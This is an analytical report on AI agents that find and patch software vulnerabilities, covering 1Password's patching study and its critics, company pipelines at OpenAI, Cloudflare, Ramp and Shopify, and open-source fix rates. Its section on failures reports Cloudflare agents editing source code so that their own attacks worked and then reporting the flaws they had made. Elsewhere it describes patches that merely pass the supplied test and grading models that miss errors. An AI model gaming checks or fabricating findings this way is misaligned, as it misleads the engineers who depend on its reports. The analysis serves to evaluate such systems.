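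If the cause given in scanner output or an outside bug report is wrong, a patching agent that receives it may do worse than it would with no suggestion.

### The Spring AI patches

Many of the Spring AI patches, like Codex's patch for libsndfile, stopped an attack without fixing the flaw. Spring AI passed users' text to an expression evaluator, a component that runs text as code, so an attacker could send text that made the server run the attacker's commands.

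The models received a working example of such an attack. Both often escaped certain characters, marking them so that the evaluator would treat them as plain text. This stopped the example from working, but the evaluator could still run dangerous commands, and an attacker might find another input that reached it without those characters. According to 1Password, a correct fix would replace the evaluator with a restricted one that can't run such commands.

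Rerunning the original attack can't distinguish between these two patches, because both block it. *Model-generated patches*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze, suggests that reviewers ask what happens if the attacker encodes the same characters differently. To answer that, a reviewer has to look at where the patch acts and know what the evaluator can do.

Models made a similar mistake when two routes led to the same flaw. They often closed the route the example attack used and missed the other, sometimes because the related code was in another file.

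### Errors in the grading

The two models also graded the patches. Each patch received one grade from a fresh session of the model that wrote it and one from the other model, and Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two. According to flyingpenguin, the paper reports that the automated grades matched the researchers' own judgement only 65.9% of the time.

The clearest grading errors involve Copy Fail. The graders treated the official fix as the correct answer, but the Linux developers' first fix contained an off-by-one error, in which a count or boundary is wrong by one. The developers later corrected it, but the graders did not have that correction. Of the two models' 783 Copy Fail patches, 248 reproduced the error, and the graders caught it in only 24. The researchers identified these 248 patches by comparing the code with the corrected fix, so the count doesn't depend on the graders.

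The 224 missed cases are 3.7% of all the patches in the study. Counting them could raise the share of patches that added a vulnerability from 4.5% to as much as 8.2%. If the graders had rated all of them as complete fixes, the success rate would fall from 26.0% to 22.3%.

The graders also misjudged patches for the Chrome vulnerability, in which the browser keeps using memory after releasing it. Roughly 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the flaw into a function that runs later instead of removing it, and the graders rated many of these as complete fixes.

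Ottenheimer calls the study disinformation because 1Password led with the headline figures even though the paper documented these errors. But both errors make the models look better than they were, so correcting them would strengthen the case for checking patches carefully. The grades for the other four vulnerabilities could be wrong in either direction, and a 65.9% match doesn't show which.

Ottenheimer also objects that the study has no human baseline. He points out that the Linux developers' first fix was faulty, and that the developers of the web server freenginx replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which let a client crash the program. Two faulty fixes don't establish how often people fail, especially since both attracted attention because they were faulty. But without a baseline, readers can't tell from the 26% figure whether the models did worse than people would have on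 the same six vulnerabilities.

### The Trail of Bits reanalysis

Trail of Bits published its response, "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading", on 15 September 2026. Wheeler summarises the objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Some prompts called for the wrong fix, some prohibited testing, and the researchers left both models on their default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones.

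The objection about wrong fixes is a fair criticism of the 26% average, because that average depends on how many misleading prompts the researchers chose to include. Testing models on such prompts still makes sense, since real bug reports can be wrong. By 1Password's figures, 69% of patches fell short even with correct guidance, so misleading prompts can't explain most of the failures.

Prohibiting tests may have mattered more. In the Vul4Py experiment, letting a model work as an agent and run code raised the number of correct fixes about tenfold. A company fixing a serious vulnerability has little reason to forbid testing.

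The effect of the reasoning settings is unknown. ChatGPT 5.5 ran at medium effort and cost an average of $2.11 per attempt, including validation, while Opus 4.8 ran at high effort and cost $2.81. Many developers probably use the defaults, so the results are relevant to them. But a company facing a flaw that lets outsiders take over its servers could easily afford ten times as much. CyberScoop adds that the study left out more capable models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

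Trail of Bits also counted how many patches blocked the attack supplied with each vulnerability. After it excluded cases in which the model appeared to have used the official fix, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) did. This is an upper bound on the share of correct patches, because a correct patch must block the supplied attack, but a patch that blocks it can still be wrong. Many of the Spring AI patches that escaped characters, for example, would pass this test.

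The share of correct patches could be far below the upper bound of 86%. If 60% to 80% of the passing patches were correct, as in Team Atlanta's experiment, the share would be between 52% and 69%. This range is only illustrative, because Team Atlanta used different vulnerabilities and stricter automatic checks. Trail of Bits itself warned that 86% is far too generous as a measure of repair.

Wheeler also cites PatchBench, a benchmark of 213 tasks in C and C++ code. Its designers took steps to keep agents from relying on memorised fixes, and checked that each patch removed the flaw and preserved normal functions. The best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent. The vulnerabilities were more varied than those in the 1Password experiment, which may explain some of the difference from its 26%.

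### Interests on both sides

1Password sells security products and advertises several of them on its research page, beneath the study's headline figures. A study that finds AI patches unreliable draws attention to a company that wants customers to trust it with their security. Trail of Bits has a more direct interest in the opposite result. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) presents a programme with OpenAI to fix open-source software, and the 1Password paper uses two patches from that programme as a case study in the limits of AI patching.

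The two sides also know each other. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, says that all three 1Password researchers most recently worked at Trail of Bits, as she once did. She criticises the 1Password paper for attributing Patch the Planet to Trail of Bits engineers alone, although other companies took part. She also says that what it calls peer review was a reading by three people from the industry, and that the paper overlooked earlier academic work while claiming there was very little. These faults are reasons to trust the paper less, but they don't change the contents of the patches.

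1Password published all 6,480 patches and its testing software, so anyone can retest the patches, including those covered by Trail of Bits' count and the Copy Fail comparison.

1Password revised its account on 26 October without naming Trail of Bits. The paper's new title limits the claim to "complex, novel vulnerabilities", and the summary now specifies that the 26% includes prompts of mixed accuracy. 1Password defended its choices as a model of plausible constraints on developers, but said feedback suggested those choices "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce". It kept the 26% figure and identified the effect of stronger verification as the next thing to study. Hoodlet was not an author of the revision.

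### Checking a patch and writing one

Mierczuk and colleagues also argue that AI patches for complex vulnerabilities may not save people much work. In a passage Wheeler quotes, they say that confidently judging such a patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one.

To approve the Spring AI patch, a reviewer has to know how user text reaches the evaluator, what the evaluator can do and which expressions honest users rely on. Someone who knows all that could probably write the fix. A reviewer who reads only the patch won't see a second route to the evaluator through a file that the patch doesn't touch.

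At a success rate of 26%, a reviewer would have to judge almost four patches on average to find a good one. If judging a patch took as long as writing one, the review would take nearly four times as long as having a person write the fix.

But the reviewer only has to learn how the software works once. Suppose that takes six hours, writing a patch takes another two, and checking each agent-written patch takes half an hour. A person working alone needs eight hours. A reviewer who checks almost four patches needs about 7.9 hours, so the agent saves almost no time. At PatchBench's best rate of 59%, the reviewer checks fewer than two patches on average and finishes in about 6.8 hours. Even a perfect agent would only reduce the total to 6.5 hours, because the reviewer would still spend six hours learning the software.

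The figures are invented, and real cases could differ from them in either direction. A reviewer can often reject a bad patch quickly, since one working attack is enough to show that it fails, or repair one that is nearly right. But an agent that misunderstands a vulnerability may fail in the same way every time, so asking for more patches may never produce a good one. A fair comparison should also include the time a second person spends reviewing the human-written patch.

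The argument is much weaker for simple flaws. A maintainer who knows the code may need only minutes to confirm a two-line fix for a missing length check. Wheeler says AI can be especially good at such local fixes once someone has identified what needs fixing.

Companies could try to save time by having another model check the patches. Tim Jarrett of the code-security company Veracode told CyberScoop that the human check might usually be to see whether an automated cross-check looked good. In its feedback to 1Password, Anthropic recommended running the patched software instead of relying on inspection, and having experts do the final review for now. The Copy Fail results support that advice. The grading models missed more than 90% of the off-by-one errors, so a person who accepted their verdict would have approved most of those faulty patches.

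### An experiment that could settle the dispute

In 1Password's data, both models often wrote patches that stopped an attack without fixing the vulnerability, and they did worse when given wrong guidance. Trail of Bits is right that the test conditions put the models at a disadvantage, but its count can't be used to measure how much. Neither 26% nor 86% is a good estimate of how often a well-equipped agent fixes a complex vulnerability.

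The claim in the August paper's abstract that highly automated patching is more likely to cause problems than to fix known vulnerabilities is too strong. It generalises from only six vulnerabilities, all chosen because they were difficult. The success rate varied widely between them, and repeating a test on one vulnerability reveals little about others. If the six rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the margin of error for complex vulnerabilities in general would be about 21 points, compared with about one point if the 6,080 patches were treated as independent tests.

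Researchers could begin by having experts regrade a random sample of 300 of the published patches. The experts would not know which model or prompt had produced each patch, and they would use the corrected Linux fix as their reference. This would measure the success rate in 1Password's data to within about five percentage points and show whether the automated grades were too lenient or too strict overall.

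Measuring how well agents can patch would take a new experiment with at least several dozen recent vulnerabilities, both simple and complex. Researchers should separately vary the agents' guidance, permission to run tests and reasoning effort to measure the effect of each. They should hide some attack variants and functional tests from the agents and block access to the official fixes. Experienced developers should write patches for the same vulnerabilities, and reviewers should grade all the patches without knowing who or what wrote them.

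The experiment should also record how long people take. One group of developers could write patches from scratch while a comparable group reviews and corrects an agent's patches. Both groups would work until they had a patch they would release. If the second group finishes sooner and its patches are at least as good, agents save work even on complex vulnerabilities.

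## What companies report from agents patching their own code

A company that runs agents on its own software can give them what the models in the 1Password experiment often lacked, such as a working copy of the system, permission to run tests and engineers who know what the code should do. Several companies published accounts of such work in 2026. The companies describe their procedures in detail and report the number of findings, but say much less about how many patches were correct.

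### From inventory to verified repair

In OpenAI's Defense Factory, agents search the company's own services for vulnerabilities and write patches. It grew out of a security sprint that took priority over everything except critical business operations. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, published in September 2026, reports that the effort involved more than 250 people and more than 100 service areas.

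Agents first take an inventory, combining cloud records, deployment settings and lists of service owners into a map that connects each exposed entry point to the code behind it and the team responsible. In the discovery stage, they scan the code, trace possible attack paths and add reports from existing security tools. They then rate the suspected vulnerabilities, which security teams call findings, for severity and merge duplicates. Duplicates made up 37% of all findings.

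Next, an agent tries to reproduce each finding by attacking a running copy of the service. Each attempt gets a new, isolated environment, which the system discards afterwards so that one test can't affect the next. Agents reproduced 19.5% of the findings, and OpenAI reports a false-positive rate of 0.81% after this stage.

In the fourth stage, an agent assigns the vulnerability to a team and attaches the evidence. In the fifth, an agent writes a patch and tests it on a running service to check that the vulnerability is gone and normal functions still work. OpenAI's Codex agents generated all the patches. After a person reviews the patch and the company deploys it, a further test should confirm that the live service is no longer vulnerable.

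Agents save what they learn in shared files, so later runs don't have to start from scratch. But a wrong note about how a service works could mislead every agent that reads it, much as wrong suggestions misled the models in 1Password's tests.

Reproduction greatly reduces the number of reports that engineers have to read. Of 1,000 initial findings, agents would reproduce 195 (19.5%), or about 123 if OpenAI removed duplicates before calculating that share. If the 0.81% is the share of reproduced findings that later proved false, only one or two of the 195 would be false. The other 805 may include real vulnerabilities that the agent couldn't trigger or that affect services that didn't run properly in the test environment. OpenAI had to repair missing dependencies and configuration differences before it could tell whether the attack or the test environment had failed.

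### Removing manual steps

OpenAI started with small batches that people reviewed, and removed repeated manual steps as it came to trust the results. At first, for example, people had to find the right team for each issue. The company then turned its ownership records into data that agents could use, and people handled only the ambiguous cases. Teams accepted 90.6% of the assignments that followed.

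Severity ratings needed more correction. The early labels were too broad and varied with the instructions the agents received. OpenAI began tracking versions of its rating criteria and prompts, recorded the priorities reviewers expected and why, and added repeatable tests. People continued to spot-check the results. When duplicate issues became a problem, the company stopped sending issues to teams until the agents got better at removing the duplicates.

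OpenAI also set how much work agents could do separately from what they were allowed to change, so an agent could investigate many more services without gaining permission to alter any of them. People's work shifted towards setting limits, handling exceptions and checking outcomes, but they still had to approve new issue-tracker entries, review patches and authorise deployment.

It is less clear whether people review every patch. In its description of the whole process, OpenAI says that people review "consequential changes", so minor patches could go through without human review. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a guide for other companies, places human review before deployment without limiting it to consequential changes.

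OpenAI gives no threshold for trusting agents enough to drop a manual step. A short run of good results is weak evidence, since reviewers could find no mistakes in 50 randomly chosen cases even if the true error rate were almost 6%. They would need about 300 cases without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A new model or a rewritten prompt could change the error rate, so after either change a careful company would restore the manual check and start counting again.

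### The gap between merged and deployed fixes

OpenAI's follow-up checks found that some patches developers had merged were not running on all of its systems. Merging a patch changes the shared source code, but the company then has to build a new version and install it wherever the old one runs. If a team closes the issue when it merges the patch, the records list the vulnerability as fixed while attackers can still exploit it on some machines.

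OpenAI tried checking deployed fixes on a small scale, then expanded the checks and posted a comment on each confirmed fix. It kept automatic reopening of issues switched off and was still working out how to allow for delays in deployment. If a patch takes two days to reach every server and the check runs after one, the check could find the vulnerability on a server still waiting for the update and reopen the issue, even though the patch is sound.

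OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, before it had finished the inventory or the system for assigning owners. That shows how quickly a mobilised company can act on urgent problems, but it provides little evidence about the automated process that came later. A later version of the page, OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, charts urgent and high-priority findings that staff marked as done or resolved. According to the chart's note, such a mark doesn't prove that anyone deployed the fix and independently verified it, and the same caution applies to the 53 closed issues.

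Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes agents that draft several candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser. A critic agent picks the best one, other agents write tests, and a developer then reviews the result. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined, but it doesn't say how many of those fixes agents wrote.

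A Chrome fix typically takes weeks to get from the main code to the version most people use. Google moves serious fixes into the current release sooner, and it is testing a schedule of two security releases a week. Even then, users aren't protected until they restart the browser, and attackers can see the fix in the meantime.

### Why a low rollback rate can hide bad patches

OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of its fixes, which suggests that they rarely caused failures serious enough for a team to withdraw them. The rate is weak evidence of whether the patches removed the vulnerabilities.

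Teams usually roll back a change because something has visibly stopped working. A patch that does nothing, or that blocks one attack but leaves another route open, causes no such disruption, so it is likely to stay in place. Retesting the original attack would expose a completely ineffective patch, but it could miss one that blocks only that attack, like many of the Spring AI patches in 1Password's experiment.

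Team Atlanta's experiment helps show how large the hidden share could be. At the error rate of its best agents, 1,000 passing patches would include about 200 wrong ones. If the mix of errors matched the experiment as a whole, about 76 of those would change how the software behaves. If only five of those changes were obvious enough to prompt a rollback, the rollback rate would be 0.5%. OpenAI's patches may well be better, since agents tested them on running services and people reviewed them, but the rollback rate can't establish that.

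The rate may also leave out some visible failures. Rolling back a patch would reopen the vulnerability, so a team that finds a side effect has good reason to keep the patch and fix the side effect with a second one. OpenAI doesn't say whether it counts those fixes.

It also doesn't give the number of fixes counted. The smallest number that gives a 0.53% rollback rate is 187, with one rollback. That result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, while ten rollbacks among 1,887 fixes would put the upper limit at about 1%.

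OpenAI also doesn't say how long it monitored the fixes. A patch that breaks a monthly billing job could look fine for four weeks. Including fixes that haven't been deployed would lower the rollback rate, because they can't cause failures in live services. OpenAI gives no rollback rate for patches written by its own engineers, which would help show whether 0.53% is unusually low.

A more useful report would follow a defined group of deployed patches for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. It would give the share that stopped the original attack on the live system, the share that also stopped new variants, and the share that needed a rollback or a second patch. OpenAI's playbook similarly recommends measuring whether deployed fixes close vulnerabilities faster without breaking services. But its tool for verifying a fix checks whether the original vulnerability is gone, so a company would have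 to test variants separately.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced plans for another sprint, in which researchers from the security company Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences. If they target recently patched services, they may find incomplete fixes that never prompted a rollback, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

### Ramp's hundred fixes

The financial technology company Ramp reported fixing about 100 security issues in six days "with 0 humans". That phrase refers only to finding vulnerabilities and writing patches. According to OpenAI's playbook, people still reviewed the pull requests.

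tl;dr sec's *Ramp's Security Agents, How Datadog Caught Malicious OSS Contributions, Obliterating Model Refusals*, a security newsletter, outlines the process. A coordinating agent launches several detectors, each looking for one kind of vulnerability and supplied with real examples from Ramp's code. Another agent tries to show that their findings are wrong, which removed about 40% of false positives in a test sample. A third agent writes a test that passes only if the code is secure, and a fourth changes the code until the test passes.

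Ramp's engineers chose this method because they had trouble reproducing complicated vulnerabilities on a live copy of the product. Writing the test before the patch keeps the agent from designing the test around the patch. The test also stays in the project and can reveal if a later change brings the vulnerability back. But the agent writing the patch can see the test, so it may write a patch that passes the test but misses a variant of the vulnerability. The count of 100 fixes doesn't show how often this happened, or how many pull requests the reviewers rejected or corrected.

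### Cloudflare's pipeline

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, built a similar system and used it on 128 repositories, the separate collections of code that make up its software. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how one model searches for vulnerabilities and a different model judges which of them matter in the company's live systems. The company publishes its totals as of June 2026.

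| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the search | 20,799 |
| Candidates that survived the first checks | About 12,057 |
| Total after adding findings from another search system | 13,841 |
| Duplicates removed | 5,442 |
| Findings removed as low-risk or assigned to the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Findings left for engineering teams | 7,245 |

Duplicates made up 39% of the combined total, close to OpenAI's 37%. Any company that runs many agents over the same code will probably spend much of its effort sorting repeated reports.

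Each finding comes with a draft patch and a test that demonstrates the vulnerability. Another agent adapts the patch to the project's style and runs the test, which must fail on the old code and pass on the patched code. The agent can't merge anything, and a person must review every patch. Cloudflare calls this rule non-negotiable, because a model left to patch freely can fix one vulnerability while "quietly breaking an unrelated feature" or adding new bugs.

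The automatic test may not catch that kind of damage because, where possible, the agent runs only the test for the affected code. This saves time but leaves the human reviewer with more to check. Running all of the project's tests before review would be sensible.

Reviewing all 7,245 patches at half an hour each would take more than 3,600 hours, or about two years for one full-time reviewer. Cloudflare says its bottleneck has moved from finding bugs to reviewing and releasing fixes. In its example of a typical repository, agents can prepare patches for 80 bugs in about 14 hours. Patches for the ten or so most serious bugs then take five days to reach live systems, and the company releases the rest over 15 to 20 days to avoid breaking its services.

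Cloudflare says the 7,245 findings came from an isolated research experiment and that its security teams are working through them. It doesn't report how many findings have led to a merged patch or how many patches reviewers rejected.

### Failures along the way

The companies are more open about their agents' mistakes in finding vulnerabilities than about bad patches that reached live systems. At Cloudflare, some agents edited the source code so that their own attack would work, then reported the vulnerability they had created. Others wrote tests that didn't demonstrate a vulnerability, such as showing that a function designed to run commands runs commands. Cloudflare now requires every test to work on the unedited code, and requires agents to state who the attacker is and what the attack would let them do.

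Agents can also fail without anyone noticing. Cloudflare found that a temporary error from the model provider sometimes arrived as ordinary text, so the system recorded an empty search as successful. Cloudflare now repeats any search that finds nothing. The agents also keep a list of tools they need but don't have, such as a particular operating system for testing an attack, and they added to it 25,472 times. A person usually has to supply the missing tool before the agent can finish, which would place those tasks at A3 on the autonomy scale of Lbath and colleagues.

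Shopify, which provides software for online shops, first asked general-purpose security agents to look for any kind of vulnerability, according to its *Building an agentic harness that outlasts the model*. The agents reported many theoretical problems and often proposed incorrect fixes. Shopify got better results when it gave each agent a smaller part of the code and, in most cases, a specific type of vulnerability to look for. A second model now has to demonstrate each problem with a test before another agent drafts a pull request.

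Stronger models didn't remove the need for these checks. In one audit, a newer model reported more than 30 possible vulnerabilities. After testing, Shopify lowered the severity of some, rejected others as false and reclassified the rest as optional extra protection. The company has scanned more than 80 applications and produced over 300 findings in about six weeks, but it doesn't say how many of the draft patches its developers accepted.

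These projects also needed a lot of skilled labour. The infrastructure company Teleport assigned 13 engineers for three months to find, sort and fix bugs with the help of models. OpenAI's 250 people included staff from its research and product teams. A company that copies the agents without engineers to build the test environments and correct the early results shouldn't expect the same performance.

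### Two different counts from Codex Security

The largest reported numbers are for Codex Security, OpenAI's product for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that Codex Security scanned more than 30 million code changes across over 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026. Human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software determined that over 500,000 had been fixed.

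OpenAI says its software automatically judged the 500,000 findings in the second number to be fixed. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery* describes them as "resolved automatically", which could be misread as 500,000 automatic repairs. A developer may have written the repair by hand or deleted the vulnerable code for some other reason. OpenAI says that people using the product decide which changes to apply.

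It doesn't explain how the software determines that a bug has been fixed. If the software only checked whether a finding appeared in the next scan, it could wrongly count many bugs as fixed. Cloudflare found that one run of its original search tool caught only about half the bugs that several runs would find. If a scanner had an independent 50% chance of finding each bug on each scan, about half of the known bugs would be missing from the next scan even if nobody had changed the code. Codex Security may use a much better method, such as testing each finding again, but the published total doesn't show whether it does.

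The 70,000 findings have stronger support because a person judged each one. But the reviewer's mark doesn't show whether an agent or a developer wrote the patch, or whether the company deployed it. So neither number can be used as a count of vulnerabilities that agents repaired.

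## What happens to agent-written fixes sent to open-source projects

Open-source projects make it possible to partly check the totals companies report, because outside maintainers decide whether to accept a fix, usually in public. The public record has gaps because finders usually report serious vulnerabilities privately, and the details may come out months later.

### How the survey gathered its evidence

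The November 2026 survey by Lbath and colleagues, the source of the autonomy scale, compiles much of this record. To rate what agents can do, the researchers collected 53,057 papers, company reports, news articles and forum posts. AI agents read in full the 1,100 that seemed most likely to affect the ratings, and had to support each rating with a quotation. A program found 99.6% of the quotations word for word in the sources. This shows that those quotations were not invented, but not that they support the ratings.

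Two of the authors therefore checked the ratings by hand. They first scored 16 combinations of task and access level, and agreed with the agents on the autonomy level in only ten. They then wrote down their scoring rules, had the agents rescore everything, and agreed with 107 of the 119 ratings they kept. Agreement may have been higher the second time partly because the authors were reviewing the agents' answers instead of scoring from scratch.

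Another weakness of the patching ratings is that few sources publish how many patches were correct. The rating of expert correctness for partner-only systems is based on the rollback rate of OpenAI's Defense Factory, but incomplete patches may not be rolled back.

For the second part of the survey, which requires less judgement, Lbath and colleagues analysed the public CVE list as of 31 October 2026, with 304,028 records published since 2018. They added the dates from 1,417 advisories and the totals that reporting programmes publish about themselves. The fix rates come from the programmes' totals, so they depend on what each programme counts as a report and as a fix.

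### Fix rates from 5% to 94%

The table shows how many reports from six AI-based sources had led to a fix.

| Source of the reports | Date of count | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's bug-finding agent | October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an automated bug-finding system | February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
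| Patch the Planet, run by OpenAI and Trail of Bits | November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW, a commercial security agent | June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Lbath and colleagues describe the first two programmes' reports as curated and the other four's as bulk. They warn that this difference can't by itself explain the gap in how often maintainers fix the reports, because the programmes also differ in the software they examine and in the validity, severity and age of their reports.

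Similar gaps existed before language models. Project Zero, a Google security research team, had 93% of its 2019–2021 reports fixed. Linux kernel maintainers fixed 26% of the reports from syzbot, an automated fuzzing system, within 90 days. A low fix rate therefore doesn't show that maintainers distrust AI.

A programme with a lower fix rate can still remove more vulnerabilities. Even Anthropic's direct reports led to 165 fixes, twice as many as Big Sleep's, but maintainers also received 3,051 reports that had not led to a fix.

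Anthropic's findings reach maintainers through two channels. In the first, according to Anthropic (2026), six outside security firms reproduce findings and write reports on the ones they confirm, giving priority to critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. The firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or 94%. In the second, reports go directly to maintainers without this check and may include false positives, although some maintainers ask for them. The gap between the 25% and 5% fix rates may therefore reflect differences in severity as well as the firms' review.

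Some valid reports will never lead to a fix. Anthropic's 94% includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to repair, for example because normal use rarely reaches the faulty code. Trail of Bits' total for Patch the Planet likewise includes every report filed, even those closed during triage, the first sorting of reports. Maintainers therefore probably fixed more than 24% of the genuine bugs.

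### Reports that are too new to judge

A growing programme can have a low fix rate even if maintainers eventually fix everything. Suppose a programme sends 100 reports on the first day of each month, starting in January, and maintainers take four months to fix each one. By 30 June they will have fixed the January and February reports, or 200 of 600. The fix rate is 33%, even though no report has been open for more than four months.

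Anthropic's reports grew even faster. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches as of 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic's page showed 5,087 reports and 629 patches, and the fix rate had risen from 6% to 12%. At least two-thirds of the reports were therefore less than six months old.

But newness probably explains only part of why so many reports have no patch. Even if all 629 patches were for reports sent by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have been unpatched more than five months later. The true share could be lower, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from its totals. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), these corrections made the total number of reports lower in November than in October.

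A fairer comparison would give every report the same amount of time, such as 90 days, as the syzbot figure does. People who find vulnerabilities commonly give maintainers 90 days before publishing the details. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the disclosure timeline open-ended by default, so an old report under that policy isn't necessarily overdue.

Most of Anthropic's unpatched reports have received a response. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, and at least 3,006 had a response but no patch. This suggests a backlog of repairs more than maintainers ignoring reports, although a response can also be a refusal.

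Work is also piling up before reports reach maintainers. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, and outside firms had reviewed about one in six. Anthropic says human triage is the bottleneck and that it has confirmed many bugs it lacks the capacity to report.

The 629 patches are not necessarily agent-written either, because Anthropic counts a report as patched when maintainers release a fix, regardless of who wrote it. Anthropic doesn't claim that users have installed the fixes. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, took an early look at the dashboard's ledger and found several patches that appeared to predate Anthropic's reports. The maintainers may have found those bugs themselves or heard about them from someone else. In one OpenSSL case, AISLE had supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the problem.

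### Patches sent by Patch the Planet

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) is better evidence on patches because the project's engineers write many of them. The work begins with a conversation about what the maintainers need. Agents then search for vulnerabilities, and an engineer from Trail of Bits reviews every finding before a maintainer sees it. The engineer reproduces the problem, removes duplicates and corrects the severity. Engineers and agents also develop patches and tests, and the maintainers decide which patches to use.

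Trail of Bits publishes a running count. A snapshot taken shortly before the survey's count covers 72 codebases:

| State of the issue | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written and waiting for the maintainer | 207 | 10% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |
| Total | 2,055 | 100% |

Of the 1,583 issues without a merged fix, 1,376 had no patch to merge, in some cases because the report didn't need one. The low fix rate is therefore mostly due to missing patches rather than rejected ones.

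Once a patch exists, its chances are much better. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers merged 69% of the programme's patches, and the share in the snapshot is nearly the same, at 472 of 679. The other 207 patches in the snapshot were still open, not rejected. The count has no category for rejected patches, so it can't show how often maintainers refuse one.

The 69% figure is for agents working with experienced security engineers, and an agent sending patches without that help might do much worse. Maintainers quoted on the programme's page praise the engineers as often as the findings. One describes "working patches that only needed minor tweaks on our side" and says other AI-generated reports almost always get the project's security model wrong. The programme chose which comments to publish, but they suggest that maintainers value the engineers' review as much as the code.

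Maintainers wrote some of the fixes that followed the programme's reports. In the first week, engineers privately reported a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours, according to Trail of Bits. Its public list of that week's work includes the eight fixes and credits the maintainers. A clear report may be enough for a team that knows its code and has time.

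Other merged pull requests weren't security fixes. Maintainers had merged 37 of the first week's 64 pull requests by the time of the announcement, including new tests, automated security scanning and features they had wanted for a while. These can be valuable, but adding a test is easier than repairing a vulnerability, so early merge counts don't measure how well agents fix security flaws.

### Errors in merged patches

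Maintainers can merge a patch that damages the software. In October 2026, Trail of Bits (2026) published a review of every merged patch that its engineers had written for the programme. An agent searched each patch for possible regressions (defects that break something that used to work) and tested the software before and after the change. An engineer checked the results.

The engineers confirmed 21 regressions in more than 130 merged pull requests, or about one for every six. Sixteen broke a function, one slowed the software, and four affected building or testing it. None broke a security protection. The true number is probably higher. The 21 came from a single run that produced 58 candidate regressions, and further runs produced more for engineers to sort through.

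Two people had already checked each of these patches, the engineer who submitted it and the maintainer who merged it. The share of patches with regressions is far higher than OpenAI's 0.53% rollback rate, although the two programmes cover different software.

The review didn't measure whether each patch fully removed its vulnerability, because an incomplete fix isn't a regression. Trail of Bits has since released a patching tool that runs the same attack three times. The attack must succeed on the original code, fail on the patched code, and succeed again after the tool removes the patch. This shows that the patch, not an unrelated change to the test environment, stopped the attack, but it can't show that the patch blocks every variant of the attack.

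### Backports to older Linux kernels

Many computers run older versions of the Linux kernel that developers still maintain. A vulnerability fix for the newest version often has to be adapted to the older code, which is called backporting. Lbath and colleagues report that kernel maintainers merged all the submitted backports from PortGPT, an open-source agent built for this work.

An agent with a perfect merge rate on backports may do worse at repairing new vulnerabilities. With a backport, kernel developers have already found the cause and agreed on a fix, so the agent can follow that fix and the reviewer can compare the result with it. The agent still has to notice where the older code differs. For example, a check that works in the new version may depend on a function that the old one lacks.

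Trail of Bits uses OpenAI's Codex agents for similar work. By 29 October 2026, it had helped deliver fixes for 149 CVEs to older kernel versions. It began by asking maintainers to apply fixes that needed no adaptation, so the 149 include some that no agent rewrote. It then moved on to patches that agents had to adapt.

Agents find the missing fixes, adapt the patches, run tests and assemble the evidence. Engineers review each patch before sending it. Trail of Bits estimates that preparing and reviewing a simple backport takes about 30 minutes of a person's attention and a more difficult one about three hours, not counting the project's initial setup, regression testing or the maintainer's own review.

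In September 2026, version 5.10, one of the older supported versions, lacked fixes for 2,006 CVEs that developers had already fixed in a newer version. Preparing and reviewing those backports would take about 1,000 hours, even at 30 minutes each. Trail of Bits warns that the count is imprecise and doesn't measure how many of the vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit.

### CodeMender and OSS-Fuzz

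Open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from CodeMender, Google DeepMind's patching agent, by October 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. Calculating its success rate would also require the number of patches that maintainers rejected or left unanswered.

In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that has tested open-source software with fuzzers since 2016. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes the combined system. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in C or C++ code, it passes the crash details and the surrounding source code to CodeMender. The agent investigates several possible causes in parallel and writes a patch. Software then runs the usual automatic checks on the patch.

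During the current trial phase, Google engineers also review the patches before maintainers see them. Google describes this review as temporary. If it ends, maintainers could become the first people to read the patches, after only the automatic checks. In Team Atlanta's experiment, about a quarter of the patches that passed such checks were wrong.

The system attaches the patch to OSS-Fuzz's private bug report. It sends nothing to projects whose rules restrict AI-written code, and any project can opt out.

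OSS-Fuzz is a favourable place to test a patching agent. Each report comes with an input that crashes the program, so false reports are rare. Maintainers have also chosen to use the service, and they were fixing 71% of its reports within 90 days long before CodeMender, according to data published in 2021. A high merge rate for the new patches would therefore not show that the agent made much difference. Google would need to compare how long similar bugs take to fix with and without a patch attached. The announcement gives no merge rate or repair times.

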